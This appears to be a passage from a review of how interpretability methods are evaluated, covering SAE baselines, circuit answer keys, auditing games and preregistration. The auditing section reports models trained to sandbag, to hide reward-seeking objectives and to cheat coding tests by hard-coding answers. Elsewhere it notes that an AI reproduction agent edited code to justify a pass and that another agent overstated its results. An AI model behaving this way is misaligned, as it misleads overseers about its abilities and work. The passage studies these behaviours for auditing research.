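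The best of these came close to a fully trained SAE on each measure, scoring 0.87 to the SAE's 0.90 on interpretability and 0.73 to its 0.72 on a causal editing test. The researchers conclude that the usual measures cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

This comparison is weaker than it looks for interpretability scores, because the score depends on what activates a feature. The encoder determines that, and the SAE that scored 0.87 had a trained encoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. Chanin confirmed this dependence on the encoder by shuffling another SAE's decoder directions among its features, which left the interpretability score at 0.790.

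Staying close to a random direction is also less of a restriction than it sounds. A direction $\mathbf{d}$ with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $\mathbf{r}$ has the form

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ can be any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. The SAE can therefore learn a direction with a similarity of about 0.6 to something meaningful. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the decoder completely, the causal editing score fell from 0.72 to between 0.55 and 0.59.

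The results in their appendix are also more mixed than their headline result. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on causal editing and in 21 of 30 on probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a labeled concept. The interpretability scores came from one run with 200 features per SAE, so a gap of 0.03 could be partly due to chance.

One SAE design, TopK, did much better than three others on the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues made, but it had no similar advantage on a real language model. TopK found 43 percent of the known features in the artificial data, while the other three designs missed over 90 percent. In an easier version of the data, where all the features were equally common, TopK found nearly all of them. BatchTopK, a close relative, found three out of 3,200, although it accounted for about 67 percent of the variation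 in the data.

These data contain no text, so nobody can score explanations on them. They matter here because an interpretability score covers only the features an SAE found. An SAE could have a clear explanation for every feature and still miss most of what the model represents.

### Tests that detect a random SAE

Some tests are better at distinguishing a trained SAE from a random one. Chanin compared an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B with a copy whose decoder directions were shuffled, and with an SAE that had random weights but the same number of active features.

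| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Probing with five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The lower three tests are supervised, meaning they use concepts people have already labeled. In RAVEL, the causal editing test, researchers might replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. In the last test, researchers remove features associated with something irrelevant, such as gender, from a classifier meant to identify professions.

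The SAE with random weights did worse on every test. Its interpretability score was about 0.10 lower, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. Automated scores can therefore detect a random SAE on a trained model. Without the comparison, though, a score of 0.694 might be mistaken for that of a mediocre trained SAE.

A test whose score drops sharply on damaged SAEs can still be untrustworthy. The score on the test for removing spurious correlations fell to zero on both damaged SAEs, but on artificial data the test scored 11 of 35 trained SAEs higher than a perfect set of features. Chanin could not check RAVEL or the interpretability score on artificial data because both need real language.

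Supervised measures can also separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language may be different because many of its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, so a random network can preserve them. A chess concept such as a knight fork, by contrast, depends on how several pieces are arranged.

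Interpretability scores can improve while an SAE gets worse in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues found that as they gave SAEs more features, scores generally rose, but most designs became more prone to feature absorption, in which a general feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature is active instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might be inactive on 5 percent of them. A detection test will probably miss this because it uses passages where the feature is active and random passages, and few of the random ones contain those words.

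### Explanations that miss what a feature does

An explanation that accurately describes when a feature is active may reveal little about the feature's effect on the model. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* credits this point to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which showed that an explanation can get a high simulation score and still miss a unit's causal role. The ferry feature would be an example if it prepared the model to give a reason.

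Four of the five researchers behind that paper later helped create RAVEL, which tests features by changing them, without using their explanations. Paulo and colleagues, as described earlier, instead scored explanations of what a feature does to the model's output. Both tests are harder to run on a large scale. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* notes that explanation-based scoring can cover millions of features, which causal methods currently cannot.

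### What a high score supports

Suppose the label "events cancelled or postponed" gets a balanced accuracy of 0.88 on detection. That score means only that one language model, given the label, could usually tell which passages in one set activated the feature. Before crediting the label with even that success, the researcher should show that the same scorer does much worse with another feature's label, and that no simple program does as well without any label. Chen proposes both conditions as a general standard.

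Stronger claims need other evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|
| This feature is clearer than that one | The same order on fresh passages |
| This SAE is more interpretable than that one | An identical procedure for both, and a gap larger than repeated runs produce |
| Training produced this feature | A comparison with the same model before training or with random weights |
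| The SAE has found most of the model's features | A way to count the features it missed, which so far exists only for artificial data |
| The model uses the concept in the label | An intervention whose result the label predicts and rival labels do not |

One way to apply the last row to the ferry feature is to suppress it in sentences such as "He was exhausted", where nothing is cancelled but a reason may follow. If the model then becomes less likely to write "because", the label is probably wrong about what the feature does, even if it predicted the feature's activity well.

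## Testing against published explanations and planted mechanisms

An intervention such as suppressing the ferry feature in "He was exhausted" can provide evidence against a label, but it can't show which label is correct. Researchers who want a reference answer can compare a new explanation with one that experts have already published. They can also build a mechanism into a model and test whether a method finds it.

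### Published circuits as an answer key

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 against published explanations of six circuits, including two for working out that John gave the drink to Mary. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components. The researchers told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, so it only had to work out what each one did. The agent looked at which tokens a head attends to and which words it promotes, wrote three to five hypotheses, and tested them on new prompts it wrote. It repeated this until it settled on a description, which took about 14 tool calls per component on average. Claude then grouped components with the same function.

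OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the results by matching each of the agent's component descriptions to the closest group description in the original paper. The agent got credit if the paper had put the component in that group. This test is lenient when there are few groups. The circuit for comparing numbers has only two, so a judge that picked at random would give credit about half the time.

The agent seldom matched the experts perfectly but looked competitive with them. A simpler system that read one fixed batch of results and could not run its own experiments did about as well. Haklay and colleagues then looked more closely and found problems with both the disagreements and the agreements.

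One disagreement was over attention head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, which a 2024 paper by Tigges and others had labeled a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text from the Pile, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases.

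That is still much more often than if the head chose among earlier tokens at random, so the label has some basis. The 2024 paper described the head's role in one task, and the head may behave differently on ordinary text. But anyone who used the label to predict where the head attends in ordinary text would be wrong more than half the time, and an agent that noticed this could lose credit for disagreeing with the paper.

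### Answers the agent already knew

The agreements were suspect because Claude had already seen the published explanations. When the researchers asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed individual heads and their functions. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the published analysis. The agent had given no sign of recognizing the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary, but the simpler system once called head 9.9 a "name mover", the paper's term for it. On less famous circuits, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

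To see how far the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results before showing them to Claude:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

A system that recited from memory would do equally well at every value of $\alpha$. Both systems got much worse once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so they were using the evidence. Their scores hardly changed at lower values, either because memory made up for the noise or because the original pattern was still visible through it.

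### Swapping heads that do the same job

The team also proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. One part of a head (KQ) determines which tokens it attends to, and another (OV) determines what information it copies from them. The researchers swapped each part separately, measured how far the model's predictions moved, and averaged the two results:

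$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A good grouping should put heads that are close by this measure together. The silhouette score tests this for each head by comparing $a$, its average distance from the rest of its group, with $b$, its average distance from the nearest other group:

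$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score approaches 1 for a head that fits its group very well and is negative for one that is closer to another group. Across five circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, while the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, but its best attempt on a circuit for acronyms scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts. On every circuit except the Pythia one that contains head 2.6, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones.

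Even the experts' scores are low, so either their groups are loose or the measure is rough. It could be rough because two heads in different layers might do the same job on information in different formats, and swapping them would then break the model. The measure also doesn't test whether labels are correct, because a group of interchangeable heads can all have the same wrong label.

### Rerunning the research

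Another way to check a published explanation is to run its code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a report, runs the code behind it, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether they extend to new models or data. The team applied it to 30 interpretability projects. People wrote ten of these, and AI agents produced the other 20, of which ten were replications of known results and ten were answers to open questions.

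More than 90 percent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 percent had at least one problem with coherence, such as a conclusion that the evidence did not support. These rates are high partly because the researchers used a long checklist and counted an item as failed if the project failed it in any of three runs. The sample also included only ten human-written projects, too few to estimate how often published papers fail.

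An agent replicating the Mary-and-John circuit said its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, but its circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favored the wrong name. Another agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples, while the full set gave 0.72. One human-written project lacked the code for two of the analyses in its paper.

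Three of the paper's authors checked the same projects by hand, one person per project, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. Its verdicts agreed with the human ones more than 80 percent of the time, but only about 45 percent when it could not run the code. The researchers had to restrict its access to files because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's code to justify a pass.

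Rerunning an analysis tests whether it is reliable. Head 2.6 might well have passed this test, since running the same code on the same prompts should produce the same attention patterns, and a reader could give them the same label again.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, compared human and AI reviewers. Three AI systems tried to reproduce claims from 16 interpretability papers, given only the claim, not the paper's methods. Three human experts and two language models then graded all 48 attempts using the same rubric. Experts and models both ranked the team's own system, also called Mechanist, above Claude Code and AI Scientist. The experts put it about 9 to 13 points ahead of Claude Code on each part of the rubric and ranked it first in all nine research topics. The language models gave it smaller leads and ranked it first in only five topics.

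The team suggests that experts are more sensitive to subtle errors in method. In one attempt, for instance, Claude Code replaced the required technique with a more common one. This is plausible, but experts who could tell which system they were grading might also have favored the new one. Researchers could test the suggestion by planting known errors in some attempts and counting how many each reviewer caught.

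### Models whose circuits people wrote

The artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues used have known features, but no network computes anything with them. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programmer therefore knows what every part of the network does.

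One such program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Given "x a c x", it should output 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) marks whether each token is "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

Compiled weights look unlike trained ones. For the InterpBench collection, Gupta and colleagues therefore retrained compiled networks to have more natural weights and activations while keeping the same circuits. The retraining penalizes any contribution from components outside the circuit. This makes the correct circuit clear, but it removes a difficulty found in real models, where other components can partly compensate for one that researchers ablate.

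In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) turned 84 InterpBench networks into a test of explanations. They used the original program to label each of 163 components with one of five roles and a short description. They left out the Mary-and-John task because an agent might remember the answer. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it by intervening. The table shows its results with four language models.

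| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look. "Mapper" is the right answer for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always gave that answer would score 44 percent. Roles also seem to depend on component type, since there are 43 attention components and 43 components with the role "aggregator" or "router". If those are the same 43, an agent could score 64 percent by calling every attention head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper. Qwen scored only slightly better than that, and its descriptions were poor.

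The descriptions are a better test, but someone has to decide whether "averages the marks" means the same as "tracks a running proportion". Two language models graded each description, and the lower grade counted. As a check, two people graded 68 descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Kappa was 0.83 between the two people and 0.76 between them and the language models. Even when the mechanism is known, the result therefore depends partly on judgment, but readers can measure how much.

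According to Khan and colleagues, the stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses and more often failed later, when they planned tests incompletely, wrote broken code, or left hypotheses unresolved. The researchers also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Nobody had planted this circuit, so the correct answers again came from a published explanation.

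### Concepts that people have annotated

Image collections provide a different kind of answer key, because people have already recorded what many of the pictures show. Klotz and colleagues used photographs of birds with annotations for attributes such as the pattern on the belly. They trained SAEs on the activations of two image models and looked for features that were active on photographs with a given attribute and inactive on the others. They scored each match using

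$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of photographs that have the attribute and activate the feature, $FP$ is the number that activate the feature but lack the attribute, and $FN$ is the number that have the attribute but don't activate the feature. An attribute could also match up to three features together, in case one covered some of the striped birds and another covered the rest.

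A feature might seem to match "striped belly" when it actually responds to reeds, because striped birds often sit among them. To rule this out, the researchers used image-editing software to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. They checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. An untrained SAE scored almost zero on this test. Two existing measures of whether features have a single meaning gave trained and untrained SAEs similar scores on the bird photographs.

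A larger SAE has more chances of a lucky match, so the researchers subtracted an untrained SAE's score from the matching score. Even after this correction, the matching score for one design, TopK, kept improving as the SAE grew to 2,048 features, but its score on the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. This suggests that many of the matches in larger SAEs depended on something that appeared alongside the attribute, not on the attribute itself.

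This approach will miss a feature with a clear meaning if no annotator recorded that meaning. The edits show what a feature responds to, but not whether the image model uses it.

### Blind auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and another group tries to discover it. The task resembles Anthropic's audit before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, except that the group that trained the model knows the answer. Researchers call a model trained to have a hidden behavior a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

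In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game. They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the system that rates its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams found the objective, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams' tools included SAEs. However, the game included no harmless models, so a team would have lost nothing by suspecting everything.

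*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging, and a referee also graded how clear the team's evidence was.

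| Phase | Time | Methods allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 person-hours | Reading transcripts, prompting, probes for deception | 1 of 5 |
| Second | 80 person-hours | Further training of the models | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team worked for 160 hours on five models and misjudged four of them. It accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Coin tosses would do that badly or worse about 19 percent of the time, so the result does not show that the team was worse than guessing, but it does show that a team can work that long and still get most of the models wrong.

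The probes flagged one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to harmless quirks that the red team had given other models, and the blue team could not tell which readings to trust. The most useful technique was training each model on a single correct answer. This restored the full ability of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs and other methods and got some promising results. They warn that these results are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with those methods, because by then everyone knew the answers.

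People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know what the models are hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. It succeeded if a language model judged any of the guesses right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each pairing of model and tool.

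| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Varied openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

With each of the three best tools, a second language model wrote many different prompts and the agent read the replies. None of the three used the model's internals. Interpretability tools raised the agent's success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession. SAEs helped little overall, although with them the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. With three other tools,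 it succeeded in 14 or 15.

These rates depend on the agent as well as the tool, so a more capable agent might get more out of the same tools. One model cheated on coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. An SAE gave the agent a good clue, features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models toward honesty caused a different problem by making them admit to faults they did not have.

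In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) removed the need to judge whether a guess was right. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and some to give no explanation.

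When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were false or missing, tools based on gradients improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were about to become output words, gave no reliable benefit. Gradients reflected which facts would change the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and so detected what the model represented but missed what it used.

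### Whether planted mechanisms are easier to find

Researchers usually plant a behavior by training a finished model further on examples of that behavior alone. Such narrow training may leave an obvious trace in the activations, while a behavior that emerged from ordinary, varied training might not. If so, success in an auditing game is weak evidence that a method would work on a model with no planted behavior.

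Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way a quirk is planted affects how easily interpretability tools find it. They trained 61 models, using seven methods to plant the same three quirks: belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily the tools found a quirk still varied widely with the training method, and no method consistently produced the easiest quirks to find. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation was not just noise.

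Two results support the objection. The most realistic method put the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterward, and it often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of the quirky ones, which passed on the quirk. Activation Oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the original quirky models but only 16.3 percent in the new ones. The tools also did best when they could compare a model with an earlier version, and an auditor may have no such reference for a behavior that arose naturally.

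Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) complicate the objection in *How to train your model organism*. They found that planting a behavior can damage the rest of the model. The *Pando* models they examined had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their reasoning looked quite unlike the original model's. They retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* study, the logit lens's success correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. More natural models were easier to read with this tool, although 19 models with only three quirks among them are a small sample.

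This also weakens a common reply to the objection. Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted rules are informative because a tool that struggles in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. That is convincing only if the planted setting is easier, and some of the logit lens's failure may come from damage that an ordinary model would not have. The argument is stronger for SAEs, which also helped little in *AuditBench* and produced little valid signal in the *Lottery* study, where the models and training methods were different.

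The sandbagging game could be harder or easier than detecting real sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform does not need to reason about it, so auditors have no written reasoning to catch. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal it in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods. Its abilities could also be harder to restore than those of the planted sandbaggers.

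Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models that acquired the same behavior in several ways, including second-hand. This would show whether a result depends on one training recipe, but all the behaviors would still be planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over from planted behaviors to natural ones. The paper scores tools by how much they help an agent predict what a model will do. Researchers can check these predictions even for natural behavior, by changing a prompt and seeing how the model responds. However, an agent can predict correctly without a correct account of the mechanism.

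## Preregistration of interpretability studies

Researchers who plant a mechanism in a model know what a method should find, but they can still choose which results to report. A team could try a tool on every layer of the model, with several prompts and scores, and publish only the combination that revealed the hidden behavior.

### How many analyses one claim allows

Someone testing the ferry feature's label has similar choices of layer, feature, text and score. Suppose the label is wrong, but each combination has a 5 percent chance of producing a significant result anyway. The chance that at least one of 20 independent tests does so is

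$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Testing five scores at each of four layers takes 20 tests. If there is no real effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 64 percent. Tests on the same model usually overlap, which lowers that chance, but researchers can easily run far more than 20. If they report all 20, a reader can require a p-value below 0.0025 from each, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back to about 5 percent. If they report only the one that worked, the reader can't know that a correction is needed.

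The same problem can arise with a single test. A researcher might look at the activations, notice that the closed museum doesn't fit, and raise the cutoff for "active" from 2 to 4, which excludes it. The researcher runs only one analysis, but would have chosen another if the data had looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much seven choices of method, including how to ablate components and how to score a circuit, affect the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the circuit was spread.

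Two randomly picked combinations of choices led to different statements 73 percent of the time. About 48 percent of the circuits pointed to early layers and 44 percent to late ones, so two careful researchers could easily publish opposite conclusions. Fixing the score, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59 percent.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Two circuits of equal size still pointed to different layers 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The method's results are therefore not just chance, but they depend heavily on the settings. The study covers one small model and one task, and about half of the circuits came from one of the four scores.

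### Writing the plan first

Preregistration means making a time-stamped record of hypotheses, measures and decision rules before seeing the data. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) recommends it for research on language technology. Researchers can file the plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework, which dates it and can keep it private until the study is finished. They can still depart from the plan if they report the change and the reason for it.

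In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan for a study before it begins, and the journal agrees to publish the result if the researchers follow the plan. A negative result then has the same chance of publication as a positive one, which preregistration alone cannot guarantee.

Both practices depend on the difference between exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses, and confirmatory work, which tests them on data that were not used to form them. Reading the ferry page and proposing a label is exploratory. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) discusses HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known"), in which researchers present an exploratory finding as if they had predicted it. The finding may be true, but readers will think it has passed a harder test than it has.

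Machine learning researchers usually test a model on data they kept out of training, which is a partial safeguard. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers can still choose a question that makes the model look good. In one study of social media, a model was nearly 100 percent accurate at predicting whether a post would get at least 10 reposts, largely because few posts do. When predicting the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35 percent of the variation.

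One proposal is to register studies in two stages. Researchers record the question, data and measures before training their models, then record the details of the final model before testing it. This would suit a study of probes. The team could register the concept and the text at the start, use validation data to choose a layer, and register that layer before using the test set.

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students try the preregistration template on a practice problem. Several would probably have tried two versions of the problem and kept the one that looked better in training. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, half described going back to the test data, even though they had just been told why it should be used only once. Six students are too few to show how common this is.

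### The debate over preregistration

In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language technology research, that mentioned preregistration. They argue that preregistration makes researchers think about their methods early and helps readers tell predictions from later explanations. They also suggest questions to answer before an error analysis, such as what errors the researchers expect, how they will sample outputs, and how they will check the judges' reliability. With small changes, the same questions would work for rating features.

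*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites evidence from other fields that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if preregistration reduces selective reporting, although the kinds of studies researchers preregister may also differ from those they don't.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the objections to preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One objection is that many projects start with a wish to understand a model rather than with a hypothesis. Another is that students might choose safe, predictable questions if preregistration became a badge of quality. The first objection applies especially to interpretability, where Olah and Jermyn argue that people need to look at rich data before they know what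 to ask. Supporters reply that exploratory work doesn't need to be registered, only honestly labeled as exploratory. That answers the objection only if reviewers don't treat the label as a sign of inferior work.

Another objection is that researchers reuse the same datasets, so they have often seen the data before they register. Interpretability researchers can mostly avoid this, because they can collect new text and record a feature's activations on it within minutes. But they can just as quickly run a test before registering it. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose what they tried in pilot tests. They could lie, but answering honestly would at least require them to count what they tried.

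Preregistration also takes time in a field where methods change quickly and others can soon correct mistakes. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt its value when an experiment "costs $1 and 30 seconds", and replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a good result. In a demonstration, Vaccaro tested in 2,430 ways whether showing language models a number pulls their later estimates toward it. The results ranged from a strong pull toward the number to a strong push away from it. Publishing code would not reveal such a search, since the code usually covers only the analysis the researchers kept.

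The burden of preregistration seems moderate. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say it added little work to their own projects, while *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which people found that it caused stress and delays but still recommended it. Preregistration can also commit people to a worse analysis. One of the six students came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered one.

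Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration should be required only for confirmatory research on applications where errors would be costly. This is a reasonable compromise for interpretability too, because a wrong label matters much more to someone who will act on it than to someone looking for ideas.

### Chen's preregistrations

Chen preregistered most of the main tests in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a study of leaks in automated scoring, by writing decision rules before running the tests. The rules often included the exact wording of each possible verdict, and Chen later added the outcomes without editing the rules. A dagger marks analyses that Chen chose after seeing the data, and an appendix lists work that was not preregistered.

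The stronger claim was that the leaks had put features in the wrong order. Chen had decided to report harm only if the scores on Neuronpedia's stored passages correlated more strongly with the position clue than with scores on new passages, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The difference between the two correlations was −0.22, in the opposite direction, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.06. Chen reported the registered verdict, "ranking harm not shown", and included the result in the abstract. Chen had also registered the check that showed the test was not very sensitive.

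Chen was equally careful with a chance finding. After seeing that a program could beat the language models by counting marks, Chen tried three simpler programs that needed less information. They scored 0.905, 0.173 and 0.924. Chen reported all three scores, then preregistered a test of the two successful programs, unchanged, on 500 new features, where they scored 0.902 and 0.913. The scores barely fell, so picking the best two of three can't explain the programs' success.

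Another registered criterion turned out to be poor. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages and planned to conclude that it relied on shortcuts if it kept at least half its score when given blank explanations. The model kept only 12 percent of its score, but it had never seen a blank explanation in training. A version trained without explanations reached 83 percent of the full model's score, which suggests that shortcuts mattered a good deal. Chen reported both figures and left the verdict as "not shown".

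The paper reports that Chen did not run two planned comparisons with other language models. Chen wrote some plans after seeing related results. Chen intends to release the preregistration file only on publication, so readers of the December 2026 preprint cannot yet check when Chen wrote the rules.

### Other preregistered interpretability studies

Preregistration remains rare in interpretability. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held workshops in 2020 and 2021 where reviewers assessed papers before the experiments were run. The proposal for the second, *The pre-registration workshop*, acknowledged that the field had little experience with this. In 2025, *Reproducibility* reported that AI venues still did not require preregistration. At least ten papers from 2026, including Chen's and Mahale's, registered predictions about what happens inside a model, which is still few for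 such an active field.

Several preregistered predictions have failed. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, predicted that a geometric measure of how much activation space twists would be higher around active SAE features than around a mixture of active and inactive ones, but it was lower. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with a probe's estimate of whether the model's answer was right, while a user tried to mislead the model. Both registered hypotheses failed, and the paper labels nearly all its other results exploratory.

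Researchers can also overinterpret a failed prediction. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe was right on 2.0 percent of 293 pairs of cases, where guessing would give about 2.8 percent. The paper concludes that this probe missed its target, but cautions that the information might still be present in another form.

*HiPACE* (2026) shows how a team can recover from a failed prediction. Its registered measure of feature absorption gave a correlation of 0.41 in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and the researchers traced the problem to differences in the size of feature families. They developed a new measure on one part of the data, froze it, and tested it on another part they had not yet scored. They kept the original failure in the paper.

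Plans can also prove unworkable. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) describes a plan to choose a layer by how well a probe performed there. With 4,096 dimensions and only 26 data points, the probe fit perfectly at every layer, so its performance could not be used to choose one. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) and *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) both have a separate category for tests that could not be scored, so a broken experiment counts as neither a success nor a failure.

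These records differ in how much they prove. The study of Weber's law used the Open Science Framework, so an outside organization dated the plan. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) kept its plans and their dated amendments in the project's own public repository, as Mahale did. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, states that its preregistrations are local files. People can set the dates on their own files and on entries in a repository's history, so an outside timestamp is stronger evidence.

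### A preregistration for the ferry feature

The invented plan below tests the label "events cancelled or postponed" against a rival label, "an explanation is about to follow". Every test sentence stops just before a reason is given, so if the rival label is correct, activity should be equal in both groups.

| Part of the plan | What the researcher writes |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The feature is strongly active on cancelled or postponed events, and not simply because a reason is about to follow |
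| History | The researcher browsed 200 features and considered three labels for this one, using a page of six passages |
| Held-out data | Sentences from news articles published after registration, cut off just before "because" or "due to": 100 about a cancelled or postponed event and 100 about something else |
| Sorting | Two people who cannot see the activations sort the sentences and drop any they disagree about |
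| Measure | The share of sentences with an activation of at least 4 on any token, in the first group minus the second |
| Prediction and threshold | A difference of more than 50 percentage points, with the whole 95 percent interval above 50 |
| Null model | An SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights; its best-matching feature, chosen on older text, must score at least 20 points lower |
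| Failure | The whole interval is below 50, or the null model comes within 20 points |
| Inconclusive | The interval includes 50, and the null model is at least 20 points lower |
| Undefined | The two people disagree about more than one sentence in five |

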